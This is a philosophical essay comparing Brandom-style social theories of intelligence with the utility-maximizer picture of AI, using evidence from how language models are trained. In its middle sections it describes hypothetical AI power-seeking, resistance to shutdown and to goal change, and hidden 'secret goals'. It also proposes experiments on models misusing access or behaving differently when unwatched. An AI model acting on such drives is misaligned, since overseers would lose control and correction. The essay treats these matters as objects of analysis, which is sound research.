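# Do Large Language Models Vindicate Socially Grounded Theories of Intelligence?

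## The question, and what would count as vindication

Socially grounded theories of intelligence hold that intelligence in the full sense depends on shared norms and on taking part in a community of reasoners. Members of such a community make claims, give reasons when others ask for them, and drop claims when the reasons fail. The idea goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom gave it its modern form. Much writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, starts instead from the utility-maximizer picture, which comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choice. On this picture, an intelligent agent is best modelled as choosing whatever has the highest expected value on a fixed ranking of outcomes.

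Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a test case for this disagreement. They learn first from text that people wrote for one another, and they have become very capable. Whether this supports the social theories, as it appears to, depends on the exact claims of those theories and on what rival theories would have led anyone to expect.

On the social theory, a ship's navigator who tells the captain, "We are north of the reef," shows intelligence through the commitments she takes on by saying it. She is committed to the reef lying to the south, so she cannot then warn that it lies to the north. The captain may ask how she knows, and if the soundings contradict her claim, she has to withdraw or defend it. The standard example for the utility-maximizer picture is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It estimates how many paperclips each possible action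 would yield and takes the action with the highest figure. An argument could change its estimates, but not its goal. In an essay for Aeon, the British philosopher Peter Wolfendale recounts the conclusion of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of AI risk, that the machine would improve itself, gather power and lock people out, because power helps it make paperclips in every scenario.

Wolfendale, Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier belong to a school that others have named neorationalism, which treats reason as social, revisable and possible for machines. In the *Introduction* published by Urbanomic, he says the school departs from older rationalism by staying loyal to the theory of computation, even where that theory upsets our intuitions about thinking. The answer to this report's question matters to the school because Wolfendale rejects the alignment writers' fears partly on the ground that those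 writers mistake agency for utility maximization. But he does not regard language models as reasoners. Newson (2026) reports in *Artificial reason* that he compares them to trained parrots, which she finds odd in someone who holds that language makes reason possible.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Training repeatedly measures the network's errors on a task and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, so nobody has to write the network's rules by hand.

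In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", where a trained model should assign most of the probability to "be". The training text often runs to trillions of words and comes from websites, books, articles and computer code.

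Learning to predict text can teach a model a lot, because some text is hard to predict without working something out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. They also gave a pretrained model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each of them wanted and what Linda did not know. This stage of training produces a base model, which continues documents very well but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

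Language models no longer train only on text written by people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July of that year, lists its training data as public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

The next stage is character training, which uses examples and feedback to make the model speak and act as a particular assistant. Developers train the model on good conversations, collect judgments about which of several replies is best, and adjust the weights to make the preferred replies more likely. Anthropic first used the term for part of its work on Claude 3, where it aimed for traits people might admire in a person, such as patient listening. It now trains Claude towards *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that sets out the values Anthropic intends the model to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic researchers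 have also experimented with training on fictional stories and on documents about who Claude is.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No person needs to have written or even thought of the successful answer. Advanced models also learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The working resembles reasons, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that its logical validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right.

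Finally, developers can connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it, the result is added to the model's text, and the model selects the next step. People call such a system an agent. In ordinary use, a conversation changes the text the model reads but not its weights. The Aeon essay counts this as one of the ways language models fall short of human learners.

### Four claims in place of one

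"Language models vindicate socially grounded theories" runs together at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

The origin claim is that a model's abilities come from the recorded discourse of a community. Since this is a claim about the model's history, pretraining is the natural place to look for evidence.

The content claim is that a model has learned the inferential roles of words. It draws on inferentialism, the view that an expression's meaning is its role in what follows from what and what rules out what. Anyone who understands the word "Tuesday" can infer "tomorrow is Wednesday" from "it is Tuesday". The claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that Brandom's version covers both a sentence's links to other sentences and the situations in which people use it, and suggests that models which handle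 images as well as text could fit it. A text-only model might know everything that follows from "this is red" and still be unable to pick out a red thing.

The participation claim is that full intelligence requires having the status of someone who makes claims and is accountable for them. The navigator's depth gauge lacks the status she has, however accurate it is.

The motivation claim is that an intelligent system draws its aims from shared norms and revises those aims in response to reasons, rather than maximizing a fixed utility function. It is the only one of the four claims that directly contradicts the utility-maximizer picture. A paperclip maximizer could learn everything it knows from human books and master the inferential role of every word in them, and both would help it make paperclips. Alignment writers who accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of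 intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, can therefore grant the origin and content claims without changing their view.

An imaginary case shows that some of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose a law firm trains a model on two centuries of court judgments, then trains it further in simulated trials that reward only winning. Its skill comes from the legal community's records, so the origin claim holds of it. If it reliably treats "the contract was void from the start" as ruling out "the seller broke the contract", the content claim holds too, at least for legal words. But when it cites a precedent that does not exist, the judge fines the lawyer who filed the brief, not the model, which has no standing in court. And if it follows precedent only when doing so helps it win, its aims are not responsive to reasons. Conversely, a visitor from another planet could have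 the standing without the origin, if it had never met a human text but settled here and made and kept promises.

### When a success counts as evidence

A result favours one theory over another only to the extent that the first made the result more likely than the second did. After a result E, the odds of theory A against theory B are the earlier odds multiplied by P(E given A) / P(E given B). Someone who starts with even odds and judges that A gave the result a 90 per cent chance and B gave it 30 per cent should end at three to one in favour of A. If both theories gave it 90 per cent, the odds stay even, however surprising the result is.

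Most headline successes do badly on this test because they hardly separate the rival theories. Suppose a model passes a graduate chemistry exam. A follower of Brandom can say that a system trained on chemists' discourse ought to do well. A decision theorist can say that a capable agent will learn chemistry from any available source, because the utility-maximizer picture concerns how an agent chooses and leaves open where its knowledge comes from.

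How much a finding supports a socially grounded theory also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. Evidence that a model has learned inferential roles would count against the view, which Millière and Buckner trace to Bender and Koller, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. It would do little to favour Brandom over the philosopher Ned Block, who also thinks meaning comes from inferential role, but within one thinker's own system of concepts, without any need for a community.

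Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of" and let the model finish. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That choice is better evidence for the origin claim than for the utility-maximizer picture it appears to support. Human writing about dangerous AI is full of paperclips, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training rewarded a wish to make them. A model that builds its characters out of human stories would produce that line whether or not it was maximizing anything.

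We first need to check whether the models' success is real. Millière and Buckner borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on reworded versions of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers, which suggests that some correct answers come from familiarity with the question. It is just as easy to underestimate a model's competence. A trained model may be able to do more than predict even though pretraining rewards prediction, just as people can do more than reproduce even though evolution rewards reproduction.

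Hindsight is a further problem. Brandom published *Making It Explicit*, his main statement of the theory, in 1994, long before anyone could try the experiment, so readers now have to work out what he should have expected when they already know how things turned out. It helps to decide in advance what would count for and against each claim.

| Claim | A finding that would favour it | A finding that would count against it |
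|---|---|---|
| Origin | General ability drops sharply when developers take human discourse out of the training data | A system with almost no human text reaches the same general ability |
| Content | The model draws sound material inferences, those that are good because of what the words mean, in cases unlike its training text | Its inferences collapse when someone rewords the case |
| Participation | Systems that answer for their claims can do something that equally trained systems without that standing cannot | A system that answers to nobody matches human reasoners in every respect |
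| Motivation | Good reasons change the model's aims, bad ones do not, and the change lasts | The model pursues one goal in every setting and treats arguments as obstacles or tools |

The claim in the participation row could be true merely by definition. A defender can always reply that a system accountable to nobody is, for that reason, not intelligent "in the full sense", and then no discovery could count for or against the claim. To make it more than a definition, a defender has to specify something else that such a system would lack.

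The two pictures do not exhaust the possibilities. Some critics hold that language models are shallow pattern matchers, which neither picture describes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tied human intelligence to having a body and needs, which is not a matter of utility functions or, primarily, of giving reasons. Each picture could also be right about part of the same system. Marks and colleagues set out two extreme views of an AI assistant. In one, the network has its own aims and wears the assistant's character as a mask. In the other, the network only simulates, and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. An intermediate possibility is a character made of human norms on top of a network that long training has made more single-minded. Anthropic raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less like the characters in human text. Amodei,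 the head of Anthropic, is more confident about existing models. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that practice has diverged from the old assumption of a single narrow goal, and that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations.

### Learning from a society and belonging to one

An easy mistake in this subject is to infer the participation claim from the origin claim. A woman in another country might read every match report a village cricket club has published and come to know its customs better than the captain does, but she would still not be a member. The club cannot drop her from the team, and she owes it no membership fees. Other people grant membership and can take it away, so she cannot gain it through learning alone.

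Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to apply this thought to language models. He argues that in an exchange between a person and a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility for the consequences, and the model's output counts as a reason only if some person treats it as one. Making a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, penalize you and withdraw your right to be believed. Because commitment depends on position, Fenoglio concludes that no behaviour could establish it, however capable the model. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

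If he is right, better performance is irrelevant to whether models have this standing, because it is equally likely whether they have it or not. The evidence would have to come from how institutions treat a system, including who may challenge it and what it stands to lose. That seems to go a little too far. Behaviour can still show that a system is eligible for membership, even if it cannot show that the system is a member, because communities do not grant standing at random. Parents begin to hold a child to her word at about the time she becomes able to keep it. Similarly, a system that could not keep track of its own commitments would be a poor candidate for institutional recognition.

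"Belonging to a linguistic community" can also mean something much less demanding. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words can refer to real things if the model counts as part of a community whose use of those words traces back to those things. People who know almost nothing about Aristotle can refer to him in this way. A model might belong to the community of English speakers in this sense, and so refer to Aristotle, without anyone being able to hold it to what it says about him.

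Anthropic's constitution separates origin from membership in its own way. It says that Claude emerged mainly from human experience and may be humanlike in many ways, "yet Claude is not a human", since it can lack lasting memory and can run as many copies at once. Both facts bear more on membership than on origin, because it is hard to hold Claude to a promise when the copy that made it has stopped running and the other copies don't know about it. The constitution also commits Anthropic to explain its reasoning to Claude and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. These commitments are institutional facts of the kind Fenoglio's test calls for, though Anthropic's own decision-making processes have the final say on questions of safety.

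## Intelligence as utility maximization, and what it predicts about trained models

In decision theory it makes no difference whether an agent belongs to a community. The theory describes an agent by how likely it takes each outcome to be and by how much it prefers some outcomes to others. It calls any option with uncertain results a gamble. If a gamble X could lead to outcomes o₁ to oₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

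EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here u is the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An agent maximizes expected utility if it prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y).

Suppose a farmer gives a good harvest a utility of 1, a fair harvest 0.7 and a ruined one 0. Her old seed always produces a fair harvest, so its expected utility is 0.7. A new seed has an 80 per cent chance of a good harvest and a 20 per cent chance of a ruined one, so its expected utility is 0.8, and she plants it. A more cautious farmer, who gives a fair harvest a utility of 0.9, keeps the old seed.

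### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that shows how seemingly arbitrary numbers like the farmer's could be derived solely from an agent's preferences among gambles. The theorem assumes that those preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
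- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble that almost always gives X and occasionally Z is better than Y, and one that almost always gives Z is worse than Y. No outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

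The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. To build the function, we assign 1 to the best outcome, a good harvest, and 0 to the worst, ruin. If the farmer is indifferent between a guaranteed fair harvest and a 70 per cent chance of a good harvest with ruin otherwise, a fair harvest has a utility of 0.7. Independence allows us to replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with an equivalent mixture of best and worst, so the whole gamble reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would leave every choice the same.

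None of this shows that an agent calculates utilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, an observer can describe his spending with a single price per life, say $500,000, even if he finds it shameful to think of one.

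The theorem does not show that anyone satisfies the axioms either, and people often break them. In experiments based on the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million), which contradicts the second preference, so no utility function fits both.

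### The money pump

The usual reason given for expecting a powerful AI to satisfy axioms that people break is that breaking them is expensive. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who could hold one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a slightly smaller salary. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 is too much to give up.

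She starts with contract A. For one dollar, the dean lets her exchange it for C, which she prefers. For a second dollar he exchanges C for B, and for a third he exchanges B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is three dollars poorer, and the dean can begin again. (Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a trade.)

An academic who knew the dean's whole plan could avoid this by stopping at C, because she would see that accepting B leads to buying A back. Gustafsson therefore designs a trap that works on people with foresight. The dean tells her that she can pay a dollar now to keep A for good. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that too, C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The middle offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So her choice now is between B and A minus a dollar, and she prefers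 A even at that price. She pays a dollar for a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Yudkowsky describes a similar way to take money from people with the Allais preferences. They pay a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back after it.

### From avoiding losses to looking like a maximizer

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used this reasoning to predict how machines would behave. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he observes that business rivals profit from a firm's inconsistencies and that competing species exploit an animal's. Markets and evolution therefore tend to remove irrational behaviour, but only where some competitor is already taking advantage of it. An AI that could rewrite itself could look for all its possible weaknesses in advance. It would have a reason to repair every one it could easily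 fix, and these repairs would eventually make it an expected-utility maximizer.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, does not require the AI to rewrite itself. Suppose an AI pays $50 for each of three taxi rides between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and ends up where it began. Its programmers would see the waste and correct it, and reinforcement learning would favour a version that stayed put. Any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should remove such obvious losses.

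Perfect consistency takes more computation than any real agent has, so every agent will have some inconsistencies. But if an inconsistency is simple enough for a person to predict, a more capable agent should be able to find and remove it. He therefore expects very capable agents to look to us like maximizers.

Yudkowsky names several ways this could fail. Training might overlook a particular kind of inconsistency, some inconsistencies might not harm the agent, and a system might get its power from running fixed algorithms with a great deal of computation, without its inconsistencies ever being removed. All three could apply to language models, which developers do not train against opponents who exploit their inconsistencies. The post *Agency and Coherence* suggests that ordinary neural network training does push towards coherence, but more weakly than competing with scheming rivals would.

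Bostrom relies less on money-pump arguments. He writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities may lose very little if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. It may even benefit, because it avoids the effort of staying consistent. His case for the danger of advanced AI rests mainly on two other claims.

### Any goal, but similar means

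The four axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent but don't limit what it prefers, so a miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends this idea to intelligence, which he defines as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He deliberately leaves out whether the ends are reasonable. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

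In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. He concludes that a machine could do the same reasoning without being paid, because it wanted paperclips. In the strong form of the thesis, such a machine would need no defect or extra complication to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

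Yudkowsky argues that if such a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, it is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. But he accepts that the strong thesis would be false if a machine had to be less intelligent in some way to remain a paperclip maximizer. Defenders of the social theory could therefore refute the thesis by showing, for instance, that a system unable to reason about its ends is also worse at science.

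Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Omohundro's example is a robot built only to play chess. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. If it has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the switch-off, trying gains it 100 expected wins. The robot can reach this result without fearing death, but it does need a utility function that counts chess games and gives no weight to its owner's wishes.

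The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and raw materials, which help with almost any goal. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring them. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on acquiring resources to recount them repeatedly, because every count makes success slightly more certain and its goal includes no stopping point.

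An agent also has a reason to protect its goals from change. Yudkowsky compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that people would die. Bostrom allows exceptions. If other agents can inspect an agent's goals, it might benefit from making promise-keeping a final goal, since they would then be willing to make deals with it. The maximizer would then honour commitments for their own sake, which is close to what the social theory asks for, but it would have changed its goals to gain an advantage.

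These claims imply that mistakes in a goal are dangerous, a problem Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value. Suppose an AI runs a hospital and its utility function counts lives saved and days spent waiting, but not pain. Anaesthetic that is not needed for survival costs money and adds nothing to the score, so the AI stops buying it. A maximizer will give up any amount of something its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in something the function includes. People care about so many things that a list written by hand would almost certainly miss some. The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence would not lead the AI to add them.

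### Does the claim rule anything out?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of actions an agent took and 0 to every other sequence. Katja Grace discusses a creature that only twitches, which counts as a perfect maximizer if it values a history full of twitches. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, she also points out that people often pay an airline and end up back at home, without feeling that anyone has pumped them for money. Similarly, the academic might say that she enjoys haggling with deans, in which case her three dollars bought her something and her preferences are no longer circular.

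The claim that an AI will maximize a utility function predicts almost nothing unless someone specifies beforehand what the AI cares about, in fairly simple terms such as contracts and dollars.

Gustafsson tries to supply the missing restriction. He proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This stops the academic from inventing a preference for contracts she has paid for twice. But it relies on a judgment about which differences are reasonable to care about, and a utility function cannot supply that judgment. Followers of Sellars and Brandom would say that it comes from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Gustafsson's proposal also concerns what an agent may rationally care about, whereas forecasting what an AI will do requires knowing what it will actually care about.

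Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks coherence arguments still give agents a reason to reform their own preferences, and give the people or processes that produce agents a reason to favour consistent ones. Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The remaining claim is much weaker than the original. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also from AI Impacts, describes only a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards pursuing goals, in systems that already pursue goals to some extent. Other pressures could outweigh it. The post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that neither humans nor other animals are coherent in the strong sense, and expresses doubt that deep learning will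 produce systems that are. The human case deserves some weight because humans were for a long time the only known example of general intelligence.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument's first step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, he points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent. It does not show that agents with other preferences can be exploited. Yudkowsky names a different result, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, as the real argument behind his examples. That theorem does concern avoiding needless losses, but Thornley observes that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot explain why an AI would have them.

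Thornley's main example is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it does not. She has a gap in her preferences, which violates Completeness, so no utility function can represent them.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. He offers her the album for her egg, and she accepts, since she does not prefer the egg. He then offers the egg back, minus a dollar, and she accepts again, because she does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. She now has her original egg and one dollar less. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses the second trade and keeps the album, because she has already turned down the egg without the loss of a dollar. The policy never makes her act against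 a preference, and Thornley shows that it protects her from every money pump aimed at such gaps, provided she knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead.

Gustafsson thinks a rational agent cannot use this policy, because once the egg is gone it is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should affect the choice. Thornley replies that this might be a sound rule of rationality and still be a poor prediction. AI safety is concerned with what capable systems will do, and a system has good reason to adopt a policy that keeps it safe and has no downside. Thornley has the better argument about prediction. The Independence axiom is disputed as well as Completeness. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues that an agent can drop Independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

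Thornley's result removes only part of the worry. An agent with gaps in its preferences still has some definite ones, and where it does, it could seek money or resist shutdown. The policy also requires a memory of past offers, so a language model could follow it within one conversation but not across separate ones unless someone gave it a record of the earlier offers.

### Possible minds and trained ones

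Yudkowsky explicitly limits the orthogonality thesis to the claim that at least one possible agent exists for each goal. People often read more into it, but it does not imply that every method of building agents could produce every goal, or that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

In the same paper, however, Bostrom says that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. He also allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit the original's motives. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but pretraining on human writing may also pass on some human motives. Surveying the range of possible minds cannot show whether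 training does this.

Defenders can reply that their practical advice depends only on what is possible. If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, developers who get the goals wrong cannot count on a more intelligent system to correct the mistake. That is a good reason for caution, but predicting that trained systems will have strange goals requires evidence about what training does.

### Predictions that could fail

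With assumptions added about what an AI cares about and how training shapes it, the utility-maximizer picture makes predictions that experiments can test.

One prediction is that preferences grow more coherent as models become more capable. Researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and count the groups of three outcomes in which its choices form a circle. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of these groups, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. More capable models should produce fewer circles and weigh probabilities more nearly as the formula requires. The prediction would fail if the number of circles stopped falling or began to rise as models improved. A fall would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had only become better at imitating consistent people would also produce fewer circles.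 The test should also include small bonuses, like Thornley's extra dollar, to distinguish gaps in a model's preferences from indifference.

The utility-maximization view also predicts that a model's final goals stay the same across contexts, though its methods may change when a user writes in another language, asks it to play a character or tells it that nobody is watching. It further predicts that the model will resist training that would alter its goals, at least where resistance could work. Aims that shifted with every new role would be evidence against this view. Stable aims alone would still be compatible with the social theory, since people with good reasons for their aims tend to keep them.

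Finally, the theory predicts that models with very different goals will seek power as a means. An experimenter can test this by varying whether power is useful. Suppose an agent repairing a database finds an administrator's password, which would speed up the work in half of the trials and make no difference in the rest. A maximizer should use the password far more often when it helps, while a model repeating what machines do in science fiction might use it equally often in both cases. If capable models with many different goals didn't use the password even when it was plainly the best way to finish, that would count against the prediction. Omohundro could reply that training had suppressed the drive, because he defined his drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers do train models not to misuse access. To keep the prediction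 falsifiable, its defenders would have to say before the experiment how much of this training would be enough to remove the drive.

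## Intelligence as giving and asking for reasons

Gustafsson's academic had to understand what a full professorship is to rank her three contracts. Decision theory assumes that understanding, but Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom set out to explain it. They base their theory of intelligence on their explanation of what it takes to understand a word.

### Labels and descriptions

Brandom (2018) argues in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that having a concept takes more than the ability to sort things into those it applies to and those it does not, though a traditional view treats that ability as enough. He considers such sorting far too common to amount to understanding, since even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others.

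He imagines a wand that lights up when pointed at something "grivey". Its owner could learn that cats and doorknobs are grivey and that dogs and window shades are not, and she might never make a mistake. But she would not know what she had learned about the cat, because nothing follows from being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until someone explains that red means "throw out" and green means "keep". The stickers then describe the boxes, because each colour has consequences. Sellars says that descriptive words place objects in "a space of implications".

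Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but it does not know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over cannot be green. Brandom concludes that it lacks the concept of red. We can still learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. A woman who tells us that the traffic light is red, however, makes a claim that we can reason from and ask her to defend.

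More training of the same kind would not get the parrot beyond labels. Brandom points out that an animal or machine can learn its responses instead of inheriting them, and can combine them into complicated ones such as "red and round but not shiny", and still only be applying labels. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a post on his blog deontologistics, Wolfendale extends the comparison to image classifiers, networks that attach words such as "cat" to pictures.

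Knowing when to use a word is therefore only half of understanding it. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone in a position to say one is in a position to say the other, but only the first implies that lightning will not kill the speaker before he finishes the book.

### Material inference and incompatibility

"Socrates is a man, and if something is a man then it is mortal, so Socrates is mortal" is a formal inference. It stays good if we consistently replace "Socrates", "man" and "mortal" with any other words. "Los Angeles is west of New York, so New York is east of Los Angeles" is a material inference. It is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it fails if we change "west" to "north".

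Brandom holds that people can already infer "B is east of A" from "A is west of B", and that the sentence "if A is west of B, then B is east of A" puts that ability into words. A logician might instead treat that sentence as an unstated premise the speaker is relying on. But at some point people have to draw a conclusion without adding another premise. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but keeps asking for another one stating that the conclusion follows, so they never reach it.

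New information can also undermine everyday material inferences, whereas in standard logic adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid. Someone who strikes a dry, well-made match can infer that it will light. If she then learns that the room contains no oxygen, she can no longer infer this, although everything she believed about the match is still true.

Words also exclude things. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other, as with "it is red all over" and "it is green". In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses this relation to say what it is for one claim to follow from another. If I(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then

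p entails q exactly when I(q) ⊆ I(p)

Anything that rules out "it is an animal", such as "it is a mushroom", also rules out "it is a tiger". However, "it is a lion" rules out "it is a tiger" but not "it is an animal". Therefore "tiger" entails "animal", but not the reverse. So nobody can learn what "tiger" means in isolation, because its meaning consists in its relations to other words.

### Moves into language and out of it

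Sellars noticed that a language made only of inferences would have no connection to the world. People also make entry moves, which go from perception to a claim, as when someone looks out of the window and says, "It's raining." Exit moves go from a claim to an action, as when someone hears that it's raining and picks up an umbrella.

An entry move needs no supporting argument. Brandom likes the example of chicken sexers, who can tell male chicks from female very reliably but cannot explain how. Their reliability gives other people enough reason to accept what they say. Unlike the parrot, they know what follows if a chick is female, for instance that it may later lay eggs.

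Wolfendale thinks inference is the most important of the three kinds of move because it connects the other two. He argues that a blind biologist can understand the word "tiger" without being able to recognize one by sight, but a biologist who did not know that tigers are animals would not understand the word.

Brandom's treatment of exit moves conflicts with the utility-maximizer picture. A decision theorist explains why someone opens an umbrella by combining a belief about rain with a preference for staying dry. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom treats "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella" as a good inference as it stands. Adding that the speaker wants to stay dry makes her pattern of reasoning explicit rather than supplying a missing premise, much as the conditional made explicit the inference involving "west" and "east".

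Other patterns of practical reasoning do not depend on what the person wants. A bank employee can reason, "I am going to work, so I shall wear a necktie," and this is good reasoning for anyone in the same job, whether or not they want to wear one. "Repeating the gossip would harm someone, to no purpose, so I shall not repeat it" is supposed to be good reasoning for everybody.

A decision theorist could represent all of these people by assigning some utility to staying dry, dressing as the bank requires and sparing others harm. The disagreement is about whether people's preferences explain their reasoning or their reasoning explains their preferences. If Brandom is right, a colleague can tell the bank employee that he has reasoned badly without first finding out his preferences, and the preferences we attribute to him are partly a summary of the reasoning he accepts.

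### Keeping score in a conversation

According to Brandom, making a claim changes what others may hold the speaker to. He compares this to an old British army practice in which a man who accepted a shilling from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he thought the shilling was a gift. A commitment is likewise a status that does not depend on what the speaker has in mind.

Entitlement is the right to make the claim. A speaker normally has it by default, until someone gives a reason to doubt her. If she had to justify every claim before making it, she would need to justify the justification too, and nobody could start. When someone challenges her, she can give an argument, point to someone who told her, or rely on her record as an observer.

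Everyone in a conversation has to keep track of these statuses, and Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Understanding what someone has said means knowing how it changes the score.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora are gathering mushrooms, and Ada is the most experienced. They all know that chanterelles are edible and have blunt ridges under the cap, while many other mushrooms have true gills, which are thin like blades. The table shows the score a neutral listener might keep if they trusted all three to be honest and to see what is in front of them.

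| Turn | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: "This is a chanterelle." | Committed to its being a chanterelle, and so to its being edible. Entitled to both by default. | No new commitment. Entitled to repeat the claim on Ada's word. | No new commitment. Entitled to repeat the claim on Ada's word. |
| Cora: "Then we can eat it." | No change. | No change. | Committed to its being edible. Entitled to this on Ada's word. |
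| Ben: "But it has true gills." | Same commitments. Not entitled to them unless she can answer Ben. | Committed to its having true gills, and so to its not being a chanterelle. Entitled to both because he has looked. | Same commitment. Not entitled to it unless Ada can answer Ben or she finds another reason. |
| Ada, after looking: "So it does. I take it back." | Committed to its having true gills and not being a chanterelle, and entitled to both. No longer committed to its being edible. | No change. | Still committed to its being edible. Not entitled to this. |

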